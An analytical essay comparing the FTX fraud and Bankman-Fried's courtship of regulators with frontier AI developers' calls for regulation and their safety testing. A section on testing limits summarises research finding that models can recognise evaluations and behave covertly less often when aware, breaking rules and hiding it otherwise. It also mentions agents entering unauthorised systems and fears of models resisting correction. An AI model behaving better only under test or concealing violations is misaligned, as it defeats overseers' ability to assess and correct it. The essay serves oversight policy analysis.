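# Lessons from FTX for overseeing AI companies that court regulators

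## How did FTX win regulators' trust, and what was it hiding?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, an online marketplace for bitcoin and other digital tokens. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019 and ran it until it filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, ten months after investors valued it at $32 billion. In the year or so before the bankruptcy, he publicly and repeatedly asked the United States government to regulate his industry while he was spending his customers' deposits.

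The FTX case is relevant to AI because several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now ask for regulation, publish reports on the safety of their own models and invite outside evaluators in. Officials have to work out what this conduct is evidence of. For FTX, the answer is largely known, because bankruptcy specialists have examined its books and people who moved the money have testified in criminal court. Nobody has shown similar misconduct by an AI developer, and the comparison does not assume any.

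### An exchange and its sister firm

An exchange matches buyers with sellers and takes a fee on each trade. That is most of what a stock exchange does, while brokers deal with the public and other firms hold the shares and cash. Crypto exchanges combined these jobs. Customers sent dollars or tokens to FTX, which credited their accounts, and they traded against those balances until they wanted their money back. This made FTX a custodian, a firm that holds customers' assets and must return them on demand. A custodian's customers can see their balances, but they have no way of checking whether the assets are still there.

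The standard danger is commingling, which means mixing customers' assets with the firm's own so that the firm can spend them. Christy Goldsmith Romero (2023) discussed it in *Crypto's Crisis of Trust*, a speech she gave that January as a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that oversees futures markets. She called a complete ban on commingling the most important customer protection that crypto lacked. She did not think the practice was unique to FTX, and said the user agreements of Coinbase and Kraken, two of the largest exchanges, appeared to permit it. She also pointed to Celsius, a bankrupt crypto firm, where a judge had just ruled that $4.2 billion of customer deposits belonged to the company, leaving about 600,000 customers as unsecured creditors. Celsius's fine print had given the company ownership of those deposits, whereas FTX had told its customers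 that their assets remained theirs.

Alameda Research was a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had founded before FTX and still controlled. This made it an affiliate of the exchange, a company under the same ownership or control. Alameda bet on crypto prices with its own and borrowed money, and it traded on FTX alongside ordinary customers.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock and bond markets, described in its December 2022 complaint two ways that customer money reached Alameda. First, in FTX's early years, customers who wanted to deposit dollars wired them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX credited the customers on its own ledger, but Alameda kept the dollars. Second, FTX exempted Alameda from its collateral rule. Ordinary customers who traded with borrowed money had to keep enough collateral in their accounts, and FTX's software automatically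 sold their positions if the collateral ran short. FTX let Alameda's balance fall below zero, with a limit so large that it barely constrained Alameda. Because an exchange has little money of its own to lend, whatever Alameda drew below zero came from other customers' deposits.

Crypto prices fell sharply in 2022, and Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back. Three of Bankman-Fried's four closest deputies later pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors. According to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*, they testified that he had directed them to drain customer deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda. Other customer money went on property, political contributions and investments.

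### Collapse, conviction and appeal

FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021, while it was raising large sums from investors. Goldsmith Romero listed three reported rounds: between $900 million and $1 billion in the summer of 2021, $420 million three months later, and $400 million in January 2022. Several large crypto firms failed in 2022, and FTX seemed to be one of the survivors until 2 November, when the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and within a week FTX had stopped paying them. On 11 November Bankman-Fried resigned and the group filed for bankruptcy. Police in the Bahamas arrested him on 12 December, the night before he was due to testify to a committee of the House of Representatives.

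A Manhattan jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Protos reported that the court found customers had lost more than $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion.

Bankman-Fried appealed and lost on 12 June 2026. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found no error in the trial judge's rulings and held the forfeiture constitutional, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. At the hearing in November 2025, the judges had hinted that the sum might be unconstitutionally large, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*. They had no such doubts about the fraud. Judge Barrington Parker wrote that while Bankman-Fried was reassuring customers, investors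 and regulators, he was "using FTX as his own personal piggy bank", according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*.

On 10 September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review the decision (Varona, 2026, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). The government has until 16 November to respond (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*). A presidential pardon looks less likely. President Trump said in January 2026 that he did not plan to grant one, and Bankman-Fried asked again a few days before the June ruling (Mediaite, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Fraud Appeal Denied*). In July the Senate unanimously passed a resolution against clemency (Keely, 2026, *Senate Unanimously Opposes SBF's Quest For Clemency*). Unless the Supreme Court or a president intervenes,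 he will leave prison around 2044.

Bankman-Fried's main argument, in the petition quoted in The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), is that FTX and Alameda were "temporarily illiquid", always held enough to make everyone whole, and have now repaid customers with substantial interest. Some of FTX's investments did do very well after the bankruptcy. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, singles out its stake in Anthropic, one of the frontier AI developers, as a substantial source of the repayments. The courts rejected the argument on the law. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court had ruled that a person can commit wire fraud without intending to leave the victim poorer on balance. The later repayments also fell short of what a custodian owes its customers. Those who asked for their money in November 2022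 could not get it, and those who waited for the bankruptcy court received the dollar value of their tokens on the day of the filing, when prices were low. Customers had also not agreed to let FTX use their deposits for investments, however well those investments did.

### What Ray found in the books

John J. Ray III, who had overseen the liquidation of the energy company Enron, took over as chief executive on the day of the bankruptcy and testified to Congress a month later. Goldsmith Romero built much of her speech on his findings, which describe a company where an outsider would have struggled to establish even simple facts. The group had more than 100 affiliates and about 216 bank accounts at 36 banks around the world. It had no central system for managing cash, and some of the account balances were unknown. It outsourced its accounting, handled payments through an online chat platform,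 and had no independent board. Bankman-Fried had taken many loans from the group with no record of their purpose, and in one case he had signed as both lender and borrower.

Ray called what had happened "plain old embezzlement" and said he had never seen such a failure of corporate controls. He testified that Alameda had depended on customer funds to operate. He was only weeks into the job, and a new chief executive has every reason to make the previous management look bad, but the trial confirmed this central finding.

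Much of his account describes disorder, including missing records, muddled entities and no one in charge of cash. But he also reported the use of software to conceal the misuse of customer funds, and that takes planning. The disorder and the concealment each made the other harder for an outside supervisor to see. Goldsmith Romero, who had led a law enforcement office whose cases led to the prosecution of more than 460 defendants, said that in her experience a lack of accurate books or controls is often a red flag for fraud. Anyone with the right to inspect FTX's books could have seen that warning sign.

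An audit is an outside party's examination of a company against a stated standard, ending in an opinion that others may rely on. Self-attestation is a company's own statement that it meets a standard, without outside confirmation. FTX did have some audited financial statements, but Ray told the bankruptcy court that he did not think it appropriate to rely on them, and Alameda's statements were not audited at all. Most of what officials in Washington heard about FTX's soundness was self-attestation. American law sometimes gives such statements legal force. For example, a futures exchange may itself certify that a new product it wants to list meets the rules. Goldsmith Romero urged Congress not to extend that privilege to crypto exchanges, partly because an exchange might list its own token and would then be vouching for something it could manipulate.

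### How FTX courted trust

Goldsmith Romero's account of the campaign starts with bitcoin, which its inventor designed in 2008 so that people could pay each other without trusting an intermediary. But most customers wanted one, both for convenience and because the field was full of frauds, so exchanges competed to look trustworthy. In September 2021 FTX ran advertisements in which the American football player Tom Brady telephoned a dog walker, a fishmonger and a plumber to tell them about "the most trusted way to buy and sell crypto". Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested in FTX, wrote on its website that Bankman-Fried wanted the company "known as the respectable face of crypto", and that this would take advertising, sponsorship, a charitable wing and a large fund to pay for them.

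She counted the appearances in Congress and the meetings with regulators as part of the same campaign. These had a smaller audience and a more specific aim. Bankman-Fried wanted the CFTC to become the main regulator of crypto exchanges in the United States. Many advocates of tighter rules preferred the SEC and thought the CFTC was too small and too lenient. The fullest account of his efforts is The Spokesman-Review's *Inside crypto’s Sam Bankman-Fried’s courtship of a federal regulator*, published the month FTX collapsed.

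**Former officials.** In August 2021 FTX's American arm hired Ryne Miller as general counsel. He had advised Gary Gensler when Gensler chaired the CFTC, and Gensler had since moved to the head of the SEC. Mark Wetjen, a former commissioner and acting chairman of the CFTC, became the architect of Bankman-Fried's Washington agenda. Jill Sommers, another former commissioner, joined a board in the American business in September 2022, two months before the end. Emails that a newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show what such people could do. For October 2021, according to Los Angeles Times' *Emails reveal Sam Bankman-Fried’s courtship of federal regulators*, Miller arranged a dinner in Washington for Bankman-Fried and Dan Berkovitz, a former CFTC commissioner who became general counsel of the SEC. (Berkovitz paid Miller back his $50 share.)

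**Licences.** Wetjen came to FTX through its 2021 purchase of LedgerX, where he sat on the board. LedgerX was a small exchange for crypto derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of a token) and held three CFTC licences, so FTX gained a regulated American business without building one. In December 2021 FTX asked the CFTC to let customers trade with borrowed money directly on its platform and lodge their collateral with FTX itself. Ordinarily in futures markets, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees that each gets paid, while brokers deal with the customers, collect their collateral and absorb some of the losses when a customer cannot pay. Under FTX's proposal, algorithms would do part of the brokers' work. Supporters and opponents agreed that approval could change commodities trading well beyond crypto.

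Rostin Behnam, the chairman of the CFTC, testified to the Senate Agriculture Committee on 1 December 2022 that over 14 months "we met 10 times in the CFTC office at their request", always about FTX's clearing application. That count leaves out FTX's contacts with the agency's staff, who had discussed the proposal informally with the company for months before it filed. It also leaves out a meeting on 26 August 2021, before the 14 months began. The Los Angeles Times found that Wetjen had emailed Behnam about a LedgerX matter "of considerable urgency", and that Wetjen and his colleagues met with Behnam within hours. Bankman-Fried claimed in May 2022 that FTX had spent "tens of thousands of hours" talking with the commission about the proposal, which is at least a year of full-time work for ten people.

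In May 2022, Bankman-Fried testified before Congress and praised the CFTC, the agency he hoped would supervise him, as "a very thorough regulator who understands this space very deeply". That same month, the CFTC held a public round table on the idea behind his application. Todd Phillips, a former FDIC lawyer, warned that big trading firms would prey on unsophisticated customers. Bankman-Fried lost his temper and told the panel that most traders on his platform knew more about these contracts than many of the people in the room.

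Bankman-Fried gave $40 million to politicians and political committees before the November 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats and liberal-leaning groups, according to the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks campaign money. Ryan Salame, another senior figure at FTX, gave large sums to Republicans. The appeals court said Bankman-Fried had used customer funds for political contributions, among other things.

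On 3 August 2022, Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced a bill to put the CFTC largely in charge of crypto exchanges. The agency had supplied the outline. Behnam, who had once worked for Stabenow, told her committee that September that the bill was a "huge step forward", and Bankman-Fried had his lobbyists push to get it enacted by the end of the year.

### What the courtship bought

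FTX did not get the rules it wanted. The bill it backed lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. The CFTC had not approved its clearing application when FTX withdrew it on 11 November 2022, the day Bankman-Fried resigned. These failures could suggest that he had only wanted a reputation all along and that the rules were a pretext.

Accounts differ on how close FTX came to winning approval, and both sources have an interest in the matter. Terry Duffy, who runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, said that CFTC staff wanted to approve the proposal and defended it to him so firmly in the spring of 2022 that he threatened to sue. His exchange works through the brokers that FTX proposed to do without. An agency official, speaking anonymously after the collapse, told reporters that the staff had been nowhere near a recommendation and that the application had not held up to their scrutiny.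 By then, no one at the CFTC had a reason to admit having liked the proposal. Remarks that Behnam, the CFTC's chairman, made before the collapse are better evidence than either account. He repeatedly said that the agency had made no decision, but he also compared the proposal to the move from trading floors to computers in the 1990s, a favorable comparison for a regulator still considering the application. His office also tried to get the other four commissioners to join a statement welcoming the bill, but failed.

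FTX collapsed eleven months into the review of its application and three months after the bill's introduction. Neither process had finished, so their failure is weak evidence about whether FTX's courtship of regulators would have worked. Bankman-Fried acted as if he wanted the rules. He argued that the bill would bring in large institutional investors who were waiting for legal clarity, and he pressed for a vote within months, which would be odd if only the asking mattered. Gensler thought the bill's appeal was obvious because it was "too light-touch". A few days after the bankruptcy filing, Bankman-Fried cursed regulators in an interview with the news site Vox and said that they make everything worse. A day later he exempted the CFTC from that criticism, so his contempt for regulation is compatible with a real wish to be regulated by that agency.

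Dennis Kelleher, who heads Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, went further and accused Behnam of putting FTX's profits before the public. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. FTX's access fits the charge. But Behnam had asked for wider powers over crypto at his confirmation hearing in October 2021, before FTX filed its application, and the bill would have increased his agency's budget and reach no matter who supported it. He and Bankman-Fried wanted the same law, so FTX did not need to change his mind. Nobody can say whether he would have bent a decision in FTX's favour, because the CFTC never ruled on the application.

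FTX had a strong reputation in Washington. Duffy, who had been visiting Congress for 25 years, said that as of May 2022 he had never seen it so taken with anybody. It is harder to show that this reputation brought in money. The last big investment round closed in January 2022, a month after FTX filed its application and well before the May testimony or the bill, so investors mostly had other reasons for investing. Goldsmith Romero based her claim about the effect on customers on a chart of user growth that the president of FTX's American arm had posted in March 2022, and she noted that nobody could be sure the numbers were accurate.

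The CFTC learned very little from all this contact. Existing law let it examine LedgerX and one other small FTX company, LedgerPrime, and the agency official insisted that it had no authority to look into FTX itself or most of its affiliates. The ten meetings with Behnam were about what FTX proposed to do in the United States. The missing money was in the accounts of the Bahamas exchange and Alameda, which the agency had no right to inspect. Goldsmith Romero had been urging colleagues for months before the bankruptcy to supervise registered crypto exchanges more closely and to look harder at their unregulated affiliates. In January 2023 she asked Congress to include access to information about those affiliates in any future bill.

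## How does an AI developer differ from an exchange that holds customers' money?

### What a frontier developer makes and sells

A frontier AI developer sells the use of a model, a program that gets its behaviour from training. The developer starts with a network of billions of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust over weeks or months until the network predicts text and code well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But nobody, including the engineers who trained it, can reliably predict from the weights how it will act in a new situation, so developers find out mostly by testing it.

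Most developers keep their models' weights on their own servers, but some publish them and cannot recall them afterward. Consumers pay a monthly subscription for a chat assistant, and businesses pay by the amount of text the model processes. Customers also use models as agents, which carry out long tasks by browsing the web and running software. Developers also use their models inside the company, often before any customer sees them. This is called internal deployment.

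An AI developer's customers can be harmed by wrong answers, outages or leaked documents, but overseers of frontier AI worry more about harm to people who are not customers. Someone might use a model to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. An agent might enter computer systems that nobody told it to enter, as agents did in several incidents in 2026. Some researchers fear that a future model could resist correction by its developer. The worst of these harms have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. By contrast, crypto exchanges have lost or stolen deposits many times, so their overseers know that the danger is real.

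### What they owe, and to whom

A custodian has definite obligations to its customers. If an FTX customer had two bitcoin and $500 in her account, FTX owed her two bitcoin and $500 whenever she asked. FTX also made statements about how it handled those assets, each of which was either true or false on a given day. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*), Bankman-Fried repeatedly said that FTX held deposits in custody for customers, kept them separate from company assets and would not use them.

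An AI developer's duties to the public are much vaguer. It should take reasonable care, obey the laws that apply to it, and keep the promises in its safety framework, the policy setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Two competent engineers can look at the same safeguard and disagree about whether it is adequate, but they would soon agree about whether an exchange still held a customer's two bitcoin.

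An examiner can add up an exchange's debts and assets because they come in units. At an AI developer, she can count test failures, reported incidents or security staff, but none of those counts measures what she wants to know, which is how likely the company's models are to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be.

FTX's losses fell mainly on its customers, its investors and Alameda's lenders, who had chosen to deal with it, although on false information. People with money at stake have a reason to watch a company. Alameda's lenders did ask for balance sheets, but Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried had told her to send a lender a false one.

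An AI developer's customers have less reason to monitor it than an exchange's customers do. A software company that gets good code from a model loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital, and the hospital may never have dealt with the developer. Economists call this kind of harm to someone outside a transaction a negative externality. FTX's customers and lenders failed to restrain it even though their own money was at risk. It would be unwise to expect more from an AI developer's customers, so more of the job of restraining the developer falls to public overseers.

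### How failure comes to light, and what comes after

A firm that has spent its customers' money can look healthy as long as they do not all want it back. Goldsmith Romero compared these customers' position to musical chairs and warned that it can lead to a run. The run on FTX began when a news site published Alameda's balance sheet, and the company filed for bankruptcy nine days later. Runs can ruin sound firms too, but this one tested whether FTX could return customers' money as it had promised. Customers could take part by asking for their money, without any technical knowledge or legal powers.

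An AI developer faces no equivalent of the customer run that exposed FTX. If all its customers cancelled their subscriptions tomorrow, the company might go under, but nobody would learn whether its models were dangerous. Failure comes to light through an incident, or because somebody inside or outside the company finds the problem first. Even after a cyberattack, the victim may never find out which model the attacker used, if any. A long period without known incidents is also weak evidence of safety, as it was at FTX, where customers withdrew money without trouble for years. However, AI systems often fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, and an overseer who hears about the small failures can learn from them.

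FTX has since repaid most of its customers in dollar terms. In March 2026, FTX's bankruptcy managers announced a payment that would bring customers of the main exchange to 96 percent of their approved claims and American customers to 100 percent (FTX, 2026). A further $900 million due on 31 July was to bring both groups to 105 percent and the holders of the smallest claims to 120 percent, according to Unchained. Part of the money came from Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment in Anthropic. His lawyers told the appeals court that the investment would turn out to be worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, according to Courthouse News.

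That was possible because money is interchangeable, so a profit on AI shares can cover losses on crypto tokens. The customers still waited years, and at the sentencing Judge Kaplan gave Bankman-Fried no credit for what they might recover, as AP (2026) reported. But a later payment could largely replace what most of them had lost.

Money can repair some harms from AI. A developer can refund customers for an outage or compensate a business whose website an agent has damaged. But it cannot bring back people who died in an epidemic or recover a stolen model once copies are circulating. Even where money would help, the damage could exceed everything the company owns, so the prospect of paying for it would only partly deter the company. The overseer of an exchange can require reserves and insurance and leave some of the repair to the bankruptcy court, while an overseer of AI developers often has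 to act before the harm occurs, with worse evidence.

### Theft and misjudged risk

Bankman-Fried told the jury that FTX had failed because of poor risk management. He said his biggest mistake by far was not having a risk team or a chief risk officer. He also said he had believed that Alameda owned $10 billion more than it owed and could repay what it had taken.

The jury did not accept this account, and the law made most of it irrelevant. In its June 2026 opinion, the appeals court agreed with the trial judge that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it. An overseer of custodians can use the same rule without judging whether the investments were wise, because the firm had no right to make them with that money. At sentencing, Judge Kaplan said Bankman-Fried regretted "a very bad bet about the likelihood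 of getting caught", according to DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud*.

A developer that releases a model too early has misjudged a risk, perhaps in good faith, but it has usually taken nothing from anyone. To decide whether it was negligent, investigators must work out what its staff knew and what a careful company would have done, and they must do this after an accident has made the danger look obvious.

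Like an exchange, a developer can get money by lying. If its executives knew that tests had found a serious problem, but it told business customers that they had found none, it would be getting money through a false statement. The Supreme Court described wire fraud in roughly those terms in *Kousisis*, the ruling that defeated Bankman-Fried's appeal, and a company doesn't have to be a custodian to fit that description. AI overseers worry mostly about misjudged risk, but they also need to watch for deception.

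### Subtracting what an exchange holds from what it owes

The basic check on a custodian is to compare its assets with what it owes customers. The examiner adds up the balances the exchange shows its customers, asks the banks directly how much cash the exchange has, and has it prove that it controls the tokens it claims. If the assets come to less than the balances, the difference is missing.

FTX's shortfall was about $8 billion. Bankman-Fried testified that he learned in October 2022 that Alameda's account on the exchange was $8 billion below zero. He is not a reliable witness, and Judge Kaplan said he had repeatedly committed perjury, but he had no reason to exaggerate this number. The judge also found that customers had lost $8 billion. Other figures depend on what is counted. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, said Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from the exchange.

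Ayres and Donohue (2024) argue that the $8 billion was a temporary shortage of liquid assets during a run rather than a loss, and that prosecutors misled the jury by repeating the figure 97 times. They have a point about the word "loss", given how much customers later recovered. But an examiner of a custodian looks for exactly this kind of shortage. Whether FTX and Alameda could eventually have raised the money is a separate question, and the answer changed quickly. Bankman-Fried testified that he posted "Assets are fine" when Alameda had a surplus of about $10 billion, even counting its debt to FTX. Soon afterwards the surplus was only a little above zero, and he deleted the post. The amount missing from custody is therefore much more reliable than an estimate of solvency, which can fall by $10 billion in days.

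Subtracting what an exchange owes its customers from what it holds is easy only for someone who can see both figures. Schwartz (2022) reported in *‘Uniquely destined to fail’* that John Ray, a month after taking over FTX, could not tell Congress how much was left for customers because he was still finding new assets every day. Schwartz also reported that FTX had used QuickBooks, accounting software popular with small businesses. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges for Alameda into the exchange's code, including a $65 billion credit line. An examiner would have needed FTX's ledger, its bank records and some of its software, but with those she would have got a definite answer about whether FTX could cover what it owed, and she would not have needed a theory of crypto prices to understand it.

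### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose an outside evaluator gives an AI model 3,000 tasks and finds no serious failure. That result is impressive for many purposes, and we can use simple probability to work out what it proves about the model's failure rate.

Call the chance of failure on any one task *p*. If the tasks are independent of each other, the chance that the model passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The evaluator looks for the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still turn up one time in twenty. She solves

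(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tests, *p* is about 0.001. So she can say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails at most 0.1 percent of the time.

If customers then use the model 100 million times, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means 100,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show whether it is. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks has a 97 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and it would still fail about 1,000 times in 100 million uses. The evaluator would need to run about 300 million tests without a failure to lower the upper limit to one expected failure. Evaluators can use computers to run very large numbers of simple tests, but they cannot run that many when each one takes an expert hours to set up or grade.

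Whether 100,000 failures is a lot depends on what they are. An overseer can tolerate 100,000 rude replies, but not even one working attack on a power station.

The result also depends on the tests being independent. If the evaluator wrote only 100 scenarios and reworded each one thirty times, she may have learned little more than she would have from 100 tests. The ceiling would then be closer to 3 percent, or three million failures.

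More seriously, the ceiling applies only to tasks like those in the tests. Suppose that 1 percent of real uses are of a kind the evaluator left out, perhaps very long tasks or requests in a rare language, and that the model fails in one out of five of these. That makes 200,000 failures in 100 million uses, twice the supposed maximum. More tests of the original kind would not help, because they would leave out the same uses. Attackers make this worse because they look for requests that get past the safeguards, and can repeat and share any they find.

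### When the model can recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Recent models can often tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and records of conversations and agent tasks from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked several models to judge which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Given one random test and one random real case, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human comparison group. Both the models and the people spotted tests more easily in agent tasks than in chats.

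These researchers asked the models directly, but a model that can answer correctly when asked may not raise the question on its own or act on the answer. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, studied covert behaviour, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The study found causal evidence that covert behaviour was less common when models had this awareness and more common when they lacked it. This is worrying because it means tests can make a model look better than it is. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with more capable ones, which I would not expect to be worse at spotting tests.

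Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of the 3,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 tests are evidence of how it will behave in use, so the ceiling on its failure rate rises from roughly 0.1 percent to 1 percent, or a million failures in 100 million uses. The evaluator cannot easily correct for this because she does not know which 300 they were. If the model recognised all the tests, the results would set no ceiling.

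An honest AI developer can give an overseer a misleading result, because a model can behave differently in tests than in use without any employee intending it or knowing about it. An exchange can also mislead an examiner, for example by borrowing assets for the day of the count, but in that case someone at the exchange has decided to do it.

### What the two have in common

In both businesses, insiders know far more than overseers. The danger in FTX's relationship with Alameda was publicly known long before the collapse. Ilyina-Orak's *Preventing Another FTX* cites an April 2021 newspaper article in which traders complained that Bankman-Fried ran both companies, an arrangement that American stock markets would not allow. Outsiders did not know how much Alameda owed. Even within FTX, the lawyers who drew up the papers for loans to executives did not learn that the money came from customers.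 The appeals court worried that evidence of the lawyers' involvement would create "a misplaced air of legality", which could equally have fooled a regulator.

An AI developer's staff see failed tests, unreleased models and security weaknesses that overseers learn about only if the company chooses to disclose them or the law requires it. Someone at FTX knew the fact that mattered, so an overseer with full access could have known it too. With a frontier model, however, nobody knows some of the facts that matter most, so an overseer with full access would know as much as the developer but might still not know enough.

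Ray told Congress that FTX collapsed because of "absolute concentration of control" in a very small and inexperienced group. Bankman-Fried stepped down as head of Alameda in October 2021, two months before he testified to Congress, but he kept control of it in practice, so the change of title would have misled anyone who relied on it. Frontier developers have more experienced leaders, and most have boards and safety staff, but their formal arrangements can still be a poor guide to who makes the decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most employees threatened to leave. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes.

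FTX grew faster than its controls did. Investors valued it at $1.2 billion in 2020, $18 billion in July 2021, $25 billion in October 2021 and $32 billion in January 2022. By then its customers were trading between $10 billion and $15 billion a day on an exchange with no chief risk officer. FTX could have copied the controls it needed from any well-run broker. AI developers are also growing quickly, and each new model may be able to do things that earlier tests did not cover. They cannot copy all the controls they lack from an older industry, because for some of the risks nobody yet knows what an adequate control would be.

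Developers also hold their users' conversations, documents and code, which they have promised to protect. This is the closest they come to custody, but comparing what they hold with what they owe would not reveal a theft, because a thief who copies the data leaves the original in place. Developers hold investors' money as well, but they are allowed to spend it, and they owe investors an honest account of the business rather than repayment on demand.

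A developer owns the weights of its powerful model, so in one sense it holds them for nobody else. But a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for attacks, and most of the victims would be outsiders. An exchange's duty is to return its customers' money when they ask for it, whereas the developer's duty to these outsiders is to keep the weights secure, much as a laboratory must contain a dangerous virus.

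### Is FTX irrelevant without custody?

One could object that these differences leave very little of the comparison. FTX's crime was misusing customers' deposits, and AI developers hold none. Goldsmith Romero's two main proposals after the collapse were to ban commingling and to give customers priority in bankruptcy, and neither would have any effect at an AI developer. On this view, mentioning FTX only makes honest companies look suspicious.

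I think this is right about both the remedies and the suspicion. Anyone who calls an AI company the next FTX should be able to say what it has taken, and from whom. But custody explains only what Bankman-Fried was able to steal. Nobody stopped him partly because he knew things about his companies that outsiders did not, and they relied on what he told them.

Part of the fraud at FTX did not depend on custody of customers' money. FTX's investors had bought shares, and Alameda's lenders had made loans that they knew Alameda would use. Bankman-Fried deceived both groups with inflated revenue figures and false balance sheets, and together they lost $3 billion, more than a quarter of all victims' losses. An AI company that raises money from investors could in principle commit this kind of fraud.

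Hidden information is a problem in nearly every industry, so it isn't by itself a reason to study FTX in particular. Volkswagen is a better precedent than FTX for an overseer worried about evaluation awareness, in which an AI model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. In 2015 American regulators said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen held no deposits, and researchers caught it by measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary driving. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers built the deception on purpose, while a model may learn to behave this way without its developer intending it.

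FTX adds the example of a company that courted its overseers while hiding the one number that would have ended their talks.

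## What does it show when an AI company asks to be regulated?

Bankman-Fried asked for a regulator while he was hiding a shortfall, but companies with nothing to hide ask for rules too. An official can learn more from what a company proposed, how it responded to bills that would have bound it, and what it gave up.

### The proposals of 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new federal agency should license the most powerful AI models. By the summer of 2026 he had a different plan, and his two main rivals, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had published their own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three plans. All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to set the terms, but they disagreed about who should have the final say.

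In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating AI on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or the government could license and inspect private organisations to run them. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside the essay. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would apply to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeded $1 billion.

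Hassabis preferred the example of FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Its member firms pay for it and the SEC oversees it. AI companies would fund a similar body to set standards and review models before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling in the American market.

Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In June OpenAI had also published a blueprint for domestic oversight, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the government's standards institute, as the "primary institution".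 The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI*, which is critical of the industry, doubted that CAISI could stay independent, because virtually every AI company belongs to a consortium that the institute runs.

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft was narrower than the June essay had suggested. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that officials could halt a model only when the danger was both imminent and foreseeable, and when it threatened to kill or severely injure more than 50 people or to do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department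 would have to ask a federal judge to order the halt, and no other agency could act. The draft would also override some state laws.

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered five principles for legislation that went well beyond his company's draft. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarised them:

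- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training and internal deployment as well as releases.
- Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, would get roughly the access of an employee.
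- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds more capable successors without human involvement.
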